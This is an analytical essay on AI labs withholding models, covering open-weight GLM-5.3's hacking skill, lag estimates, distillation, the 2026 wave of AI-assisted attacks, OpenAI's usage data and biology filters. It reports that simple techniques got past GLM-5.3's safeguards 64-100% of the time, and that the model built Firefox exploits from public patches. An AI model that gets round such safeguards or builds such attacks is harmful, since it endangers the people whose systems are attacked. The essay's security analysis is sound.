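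Longer delays would be more worrying. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on his blog that arbitrary and unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". If he is right, developers will keep training models and using them internally but wait longer to ask for permission to release them, and the hidden gap between internal and public models will grow even if each official review is brief. A fixed 30-day review would do much less damage than an open-ended one, because companies could plan for it.

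### What the holds cost people without access

The case for Anthropic's hold is fairly strong. In April the company had no safeguards it trusted, and a public release would have given attackers the model on the same day as Mozilla. Anthropic announced the danger, gave defenders the model and ended the hold within months. Browser users are safer because Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before a similar model was on public sale.

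Lifland, however, tentatively thinks that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because models at that level pose little risk of a global catastrophe. He adds that a limited release gives up most of the benefits of a public one, including a wider understanding of what AI can do. Anthropic also judged the risk of a global catastrophe to be low in its system card, but it was trying to prevent serious harms short of that, such as a wave of ransomware against hospitals.

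His argument is stronger for the people Anthropic left out. The company chose its first partners because so many others depend on their software, which made sense if it could manage only about 50. But small companies also run software that attackers target, and many have no security team. They benefit when Microsoft patches Windows, but they get no help with their own code and may take weeks to install the updates. In the meantime, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw it fixed.

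Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It was then expanding Glasswing to about 200 organizations. Public models were a partial substitute, because they could already find large numbers of flaws. Anthropic also gave qualifying customers the tools that its partners had built around Mythos Preview, such as software that maps a program's code and sorts the model's findings. It didn't set up a broad application process until October 6, six months after the first partners got the model, when it opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals.

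## Freely downloadable models reach withheld hacking ability in 2026

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can find software flaws and build attacks on them without human help. So when Anthropic let security professionals apply for its strongest hacking tools on October 6, anyone could already download a rival model with some of the same skills. The case for a stored-up shock depends on withheld abilities getting out anyway, and guarding a model more closely doesn't stop a rival from building a similar one. DeepSeek-R1 caught up with American models this way in 2025, but it mostly hurt investors, whereas GLM-5.3 put an ability that Anthropic had withheld as too dangerous within reach of criminals.

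### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

Anthropic had hoped to give defenders a head start, but its researchers said in September that attackers now had similar models. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of a free rival. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking.

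eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

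Z.ai had therefore caught up with Anthropic at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. This gap protects potential victims less than the scores suggest, because a criminal can run a cheap model many times and only one attempt has to succeed.

Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports the researcher's comments and the precautions Z.ai listed, which were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks.

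Screening and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights faces only the refusals trained into the model, and Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai may have learned what its model could do in two weeks of testing, but that gave other people very little time to prepare.

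Another Chinese lab, Moonshot, tried to make the model itself worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Removing knowledge should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, since someone has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. It is still a modest precaution for a model that anyone has been able to download since November 4.

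### How long open models take to catch up

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers give both the same tests, match each open model with a closed one that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

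The low and high ends of the recent estimate come from different tests. On 70 short tasks that each require particular hacking skills, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months before it. AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it.

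AISI trusts the longer test less because it has only a few networks to run it on. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know how to hack the next machine or because it can't carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it found.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index, which combines many kinds of test, including mathematics and programming. That gap is 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months, or 7 points. On its separate hacking index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.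 The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka later estimated the general lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
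| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

Open models can be close to the frontier on average but further behind in a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture. Hacking seems to be another skill where open developers are slower.

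A jump at the frontier may also explain why the estimated lag in hacking was higher in October than in July. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. After a jump like that, the lag grows by a month every month until an open model catches up, so the higher figure in October doesn't mean Chinese developers had slowed down.

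GLM-5.3 was released in August. Six or seven months earlier was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by Barry's measure the open model had probably not fully caught up with the withheld one. This fits GLM-5.3's low score on ExploitBench better than it fits Anthropic's comparison of the two models.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged from its own tests that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's four-month figure is for the same model, and both findings can be right because closed models improved a great deal in four months.

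### The months that release dates leave out

All these estimates count from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time its developer used it privately. Mythos shows how much this can matter. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, between four and five months after Anthropic announced it, and less than three months after the restricted public version, Fable 5, went on sale. All three figures somewhat understate how far Z.ai was behind, since GLM-5.3 was still worse at writing attacks.

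The hidden gap should be measured from when staff begin using the model, but Toner's adaptation buffer starts only when people know what is coming. For defenders outside Anthropic, that was in April. Counting from Fable 5's release in June would leave out about three and a half months of use inside Anthropic, including two months when defenders already knew what was coming. Z.ai must also have had GLM-5.3 for some time before August, so the gap between the two companies' internal models could have been smaller or larger than any of these figures.

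The general index also leaves out unreleased models. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI inferred from this that the real lag may exceed four months. Nobody outside the companies can work out how much longer it might be.

Price also matters to attackers. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was worse at the long attack, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

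### How a public release helps rivals catch up

A company that sells a powerful model also gives its competitors material to learn from. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, without needing the stronger model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way, but they have to detect it among millions of ordinary requests. A withheld model has far fewer users, so its developer can watch them more closely.

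On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly answered the charge in talks in July by defending distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself.

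Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. An unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

According to a White House memorandum of April 23, distilled models don't reproduce the original's full performance and only appear comparable on certain benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. The memorandum is hard to reconcile with the official's explanation, because if distilled models look better on tests than they really are, distillation can't be the main reason that Chinese models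 have become nearly as capable.

GLM-5.3 probably didn't get its hacking skills by copying Mythos. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, and Fable 5 passed requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an ordinary customer account wouldn't have provided examples of Mythos writing attacks. Z.ai says the skills emerged during the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 may have learned general programming from public American models.

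Z.ai built GLM-5.3, which has much of the withheld ability, less than five months after Anthropic announced it, so withholding gave only a short delay. But if Anthropic had sold the full model in April, Z.ai could also have trained on its attacks, and GLM-5.3 might have arrived sooner or been better at exploiting flaws. The earlier argument for closing an overhang holds only if early release doesn't speed up later progress, and distillation could directly speed it up.

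### Firefox's unshipped fixes

In October, Epoch AI tested what a criminal could do with GLM-5.3. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in the Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before most users get the update. An attacker can study the correction to learn about the flaw, then use it against people who don't yet have the fix. Security researchers call the time between the code's publication and the user's update the "patch gap".

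*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies that hosted the model for the researchers, including Z.ai, blocked their requests.

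The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic setup. A criminal starting from nothing might therefore spend far more than $1,000 on the first attack, although a group that sold its setup to others could spread the cost. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome, but failed. They warned that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, and suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate because its early hacking scores looked higher.

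Mythos Preview had done similar work months earlier. In June, Anthropic reported that the model had built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches and eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows. The two Firefox results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted individual patches while Epoch AI counted releases, and an attacker needs only one usable fix in each release. Anthropic published its warning more than three months before Mozilla released the first version that GLM-5.3 broke, so software companies knew about this danger before a free model could exploit it.

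### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organizations in several sectors reported incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally developed for authorized security tests, let an AI model search for weaknesses and try to break in. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a way back into the victim's network.

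The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC said such attacks were cheap largely because these frameworks were widely available and attackers could combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Breach reports also rose sharply in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate. People think many of these breaches involved AI, but the reports alone don't show how many. A single break-in at a supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file their own reports.

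The most sudden disruption came from a flaw that defenders had found. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word got out before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would use the flaws before website owners could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

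The feared wave of attacks hadn't appeared by October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. The precautions may have helped, and the danger may have been smaller than people feared. The scare still did some harm, because people lost access to large websites that nobody had broken into.

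### Whether this was the predicted shock

The timing fits the prediction. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, the attacks rose from September, and the NCSC named cheap open models as one reason. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have contributed to the start of the rise, because Moonshot didn't publish its weights until November.

But the attackers don't seem to have relied on the ability Anthropic withheld, which was finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers no capability a typical attacker lacked. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less than people. Attackers could have done much of this with models that had been on public sale for months, and some evidently did, since the NCSC also blamed illegal resellers of commercial models.

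The autumn attacks mostly exposed an absorption gap. Attackers had adopted public AI tools faster than their victims had fixed old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs. Releasing Mythos Preview earlier wouldn't have fixed these weaknesses. The stored-up shock argument is about the hidden gap, and these attacks provide little evidence about what happens when a model with the full skills of Mythos becomes free to download.

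The NCSC added that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This advice is useful but only partly reassuring. Even before AI agents, attackers mostly used known flaws that companies hadn't patched. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that these flaws stay unpatched because security teams have to test updates first and many fixes require downtime. A hospital that needs a month to install an update is in much more danger when an agent can exploit the flaw in a day than it was when a criminal needed weeks, even though the flaw is no more novel.

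Familiar kinds of attack can also overwhelm a regulator or response team if there are enough of them, and Japan's figures show how quickly the load can grow.

The NCSC's account is good evidence about ordinary attacks but weaker evidence about the most skilled ones. The agency said that the AI agents are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. A careful intruder who used GLM-5.3 to exploit an unknown flaw would be much less likely to appear in its reports.

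By the start of November, British officials had seen software companies find and fix far more flaws, but no matching rise in exploitation. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warning that such a rise was a "real prospect". This is compatible with the agency's later report, because attackers can use AI to break in through old weaknesses more often without using the newly found flaws. By early December, AI had made ordinary hacking noticeably worse, but the sudden wave of sophisticated attacks feared in April had not arrived.

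### What defenders did with the time

Major software products had fewer easy flaws left to find when GLM-5.3 was released than in April, because the largest software companies had spent the intervening months fixing them. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws through Project Glasswing, and Horne said that major providers were fixing hundreds in a single update. Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand in one month.

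But each fix also creates a patch gap, the wait between publishing the fix and getting it to users. Although defenders had spent much of the summer finding flaws, the Firefox experiment shows that they hadn't shortened this gap enough. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Epoch AI built its attacks in under two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. They don't claim to know whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

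Organizations that only use software had a simpler job, and many didn't do it. According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told them in the spring to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates they would have to install quickly. In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that organizations had months to prepare. In November the NCSC was still describing forgotten keys and unprotected systems. Some owners had no staff to fix these problems, and others may not have taken the warnings seriously.

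This weakens Christiano's hope that good information can substitute for experience. Officials gave specific warnings, but many organizations did too little. Sutskever would expect this, since he thinks people have to see what AI can do. The noisy attacks of the autumn may persuade more managers than the April announcement did. Most victims will survive them, which is a condition for Patel's comparison with airplanes to hold.

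This doesn't mean Anthropic should have sold Mythos Preview in April. The organizations that attackers hit in the autumn could already have bought models that could find a forgotten key, so a stronger model would have added little to their defenses. Attackers would have gained a tool for finding and exploiting unknown flaws about five months before a weaker one became available in GLM-5.3. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

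The best evidence on the other side comes from defenders who used public models. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find the PHP flaws before any known attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

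Delangue's argument is stronger for organizations whose engineers can start using a new model within days, such as Hugging Face, while Papadatos's is stronger for nearly everyone else. Anthropic could have helped more of the first group by widening limited access before October. Giving them a restricted public model earlier would also have had little downside, if the safeguards were ready. Full public access in April would probably have helped attackers more than defenders, because attackers could have used the model immediately against organizations that take months to respond.

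Government rules can widen the difference between closed and open developers. The voluntary US process that delayed GPT-5.6 by two weeks reportedly doesn't cover open models. American officials can delay a model that its developer can still monitor and switch off, but Z.ai alone decides when to publish its open models, which can't be recalled after release.

Frontier models have since become more capable. On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organizations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC wants organizations to take whatever they can off the internet and install fixes within hours. If AISI's summer estimate of the lag between frontier and free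 models still holds, a free model could have the same ability between April and July 2027.

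## Abilities that are public but little used: OpenAI's 2026 report

The victims of the autumn attacks could have used models that were already available to look for their own weak spots. If people make little use of such models, releasing a stronger one may do little to prepare them. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it published data on how much of ChatGPT's ability they don't use.

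OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. This is narrower than the absorption gap, because people can also adjust to AI without using it. A bank that stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity has adjusted to voice cloning, even if its staff have never used ChatGPT.

OpenAI used the term "capability overhang" inconsistently. Three days earlier, its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) had compared what AI can do with the value people get from it. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for governments, described a gap between people who take advantage of AI and everybody else in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). That gap would disappear if everyone used AI equally badly, even though people would still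 be getting less value from AI than they could.

### How OpenAI measured the gap

OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while it works out an answer. Harder questions usually take more of them, so the company treats the count as a sign of how deeply someone uses the model, and calls it "thinking capabilities". It compared customers on the $20-a-month Plus plan, who all had the same reasoning models and tools. The customer at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a typical power user, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median customer.

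Power users used almost three times as many tokens per message, which accounts for only part of that difference, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus customer, even without counting Codex, the tool the company's engineers mostly use.

In a comparison of more than 70 countries, Plus subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. But $20 a month is a lot of money in Pakistan, and OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually heavy users. The ranking may therefore depend more on who subscribes than on how well a country has adapted. The gap between countries also varied by task. Users in Singapore sent over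 three times as many coding messages per person as users in a typical country, while the leaders in information and creative media were only 46% ahead.

Many business users hadn't tried the more advanced tools. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

OpenAI proposed teaching people to use AI and building it into institutions. It offers governments school programs, skills certificates and startup accelerators, and help with health, cybersecurity and disaster planning. In Estonia, where every secondary school has a version of ChatGPT, more than 60% of teachers use it weekly. None of these measures involves releasing stronger models sooner, although OpenAI had long argued that people adjust to AI by using it.

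### What the count of tokens leaves out

The sevenfold difference compares users with one another, and there would probably be a similar difference between a library's heaviest borrowers and its median member. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the measure doesn't capture the true limit of its tools. Its GDPval test, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer, and OpenAI says frontier models could do about 70% of those tasks as well as industry experts. But it doesn't report how many such tasks its customers give the models, so we can't measure the gap it defines.

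Token counts also measure how much a customer uses, which is a poor guide to what the customer gets. A customer may use many tokens because the problem is hard or because the question was muddled. *AI for self empowerment* equates seven times the thinking power with seven times the computing power, and OpenAI sells access to computing power.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* says the warning is "also advertising". The German technology site objects that the figures don't show that heavier use makes a country more productive, and that OpenAI can't see how much people use its rivals' models. It adds that the 19% who have never used data analysis may have no data to analyze. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* notes that Microsoft's chief executive had recently made a similar argument about underused models, and that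 OpenAI was reportedly considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans is harsher in *How will OpenAI compete?* He thinks talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid saying that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning it doesn't yet meet a strong need for most of its users. In 2025, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages, an average of under three a day, and only 5% pay. Evans doubts that a better model will help someone who can't think of anything to ask this week.

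If he is right about those users, their unused access isn't storing up a shock, because the model would change little for them directly. They could still be affected by someone else's use, such as a competitor's or a criminal's.

### People who judge AI by a weak product

Figures that Altman gave in August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, are stronger evidence of neglect. Paying customers had had reasoning models for eleven months, but until GPT-5, ChatGPT's users had to choose them from a menu. On a given day, 7% of Plus users and fewer than 1% of free users did so. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically, and the shares rose to 24% and 7%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the menu.

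Curiosity about a new product may explain some of the rise. Still, a change to the menu evidently did more to spread the use of reasoning than eleven months of availability had. A public ability can therefore have a sudden effect even if nobody hid it, as happened with ChatGPT in 2022.

In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while its best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, or find and exploit flaws in computer systems. Willison pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, whose knowledge stopped in April 2024. Many people would expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the most capable one.

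Paying for the best model doesn't necessarily correct the impression. Karpathy explained that progress had been fastest in work with checkable answers, such as code that can be tested, and in work that businesses pay well for. Someone who uses the strongest model for recipes and travel advice may barely notice the difference. According to The Decoder, he concluded that these people and the professionals who use the latest models for programming, math and research are talking past each other. Sutskever's point that people have to see powerful AI to believe in it therefore needs qualifying, because what they see depends on which product they use and what they ask it to do.

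### Where the gains get stuck

Even people who adopt AI eagerly may produce much less with it than its abilities suggest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. This table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

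| Stage of the work | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Agents that work alone explain part of the difference, because they contributed about 40 of the 180 percentage points but can't release software themselves, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%, so most of the difference remains.

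Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the need for people to review the changes, test the product and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two count equally at some stage of the work, doubling AI's output with human effort unchanged raises that stage's production by about 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

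New apps multiplied in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, and its measurements of individual developers stop in December 2025, so later models may have eased some of these limits. But Project Glasswing ran into the same problem in 2026, when maintainers couldn't write patches as fast as Anthropic reported flaws.

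Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* finds a similar shortfall in what people ask AI to do. Researchers had rated 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs as suitable for AI, but Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic names legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to check the work as possible reasons. The comparison could overstate the gap, because Anthropic leaves out rivals' models and gives only half credit when Claude assists a person instead of doing the task alone. A profession that used Claude as an assistant for every task would score only 50%. The comparison could also understate the gap, because the 94% reflects what models could do in early 2023, and today's models can do far more.

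Schools have had trouble getting students to use AI tutors regularly. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial of an AI math tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and scores rose about as much as they do with the same exercises and no AI. LA School Report describes another study, by a Stanford center, in which students were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutoring program but averaged two minutes in one district and five in another.

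### What a release does to the total

When a company releases a withheld model, the hidden gap shrinks and the absorption gap grows by the same amount. The release doesn't immediately change the total distance between the best model that exists and what society has adjusted to. That total shrinks only if people then adjust faster than the company improves its next model.

The toy model makes an assumption favorable to release, that people absorb new abilities faster whenever public models pull further ahead of them. Even so, at the model's absorption rate, doubling the pace of public improvement doubles the lasting gap. Real institutions often respond less than the model assumes. A project with one overworked reviewer doesn't review faster because more code arrives, and students who ignore an AI tutor probably won't start using it because it got better at algebra. For them, faster releases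 mostly widen the absorption gap.

The gap in AI use between OpenAI's business customers seems to have widened in this way. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that firms at the 95th percentile used 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much a year earlier. Its *Enterprise signals* finds that the top tenth of firms used 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June. All these firms had access to the same models, and OpenAI released several better ones during those months.

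The second comparison probably overstates the gap. OpenAI selects the top tenth again each month by the same measure it reports, and an agent that runs for hours uses far more tokens than a conversation. Typical firms' use also roughly doubled or more over the year. But public release clearly didn't bring them level with the leaders.

A long hold is still risky, because an organization that adjusts slowly to public models will be no better prepared for a stronger one that leaks. But slow adjustment also means that a company can't assume it has prepared people by putting a model on sale. More reviewers, staff training and quicker software updates would often reduce the danger more than an earlier launch.

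### Why people may still need the release

Withholding a model keeps people from practicing with it, even if they would have learned slowly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't fall.

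Anthropic has better evidence that users learn. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the difference in success rate at about 4 percentage points after adjusting for the type of task, the model and the country. Practice may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations had succeeded, and people who did badly may have given up.

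Experienced users can also respond to a better model very quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Use of OpenAI's agents grew about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web (2026), and Codex reached roughly 8 million weekly users in mid-July. That is less than 1% of ChatGPT's users, who number more than 1 billion according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

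A small minority of users may be enough to prevent a sudden shock if they warn everyone else. Karpathy thought the people who used the best coding models professionally took AI's hacking abilities most seriously. But warnings don't always reach other people. Few teachers, for example, heard about GPT-3 from the developers who used it.

A company could also choose the early users itself. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and governments paid attention within weeks. But the company has to guess which users will find something important. OpenAI wrote in January that finding new uses for AI tools takes a community of people exploring them, and its own early experience with misuse supports this. Outsiders also have to trust what the chosen users report, as they did with Mythos.

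## Biological weapons knowledge: an ability held back inside public models

A company can also sell a model to the public but block one of its abilities. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have done this with the parts of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Customers can use the new model for programming, law or accounting, but a filter blocks certain biology answers or passes the question to a weaker model.

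### From a narrow filter to a whole subject

Anthropic started with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It used classifiers, the kind of checking system it later built around Fable 5, to screen questions and answers and block a narrow set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the filters targeted extended help with a whole weapons project, not single facts that anyone can look up. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 needed this protection, but it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. It also wanted to practice with the filters before they became essential.

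OpenAI described a similar plan that June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Its models would explain sensitive topics in general terms and leave out the practical detail a novice would need. Monitoring systems would block suspicious answers, and staff could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, alert the police. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak calling it the first model the company had rated "High" for biological risk. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that OpenAI switched on the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

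In April 2026 Anthropic judged the biological risk of Mythos Preview to be low, but by June it no longer trusted a narrow filter, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives two reasons: well-funded attackers might seek help with risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one gene-therapy test, the models outperformed specialized protein software without task-specific training.

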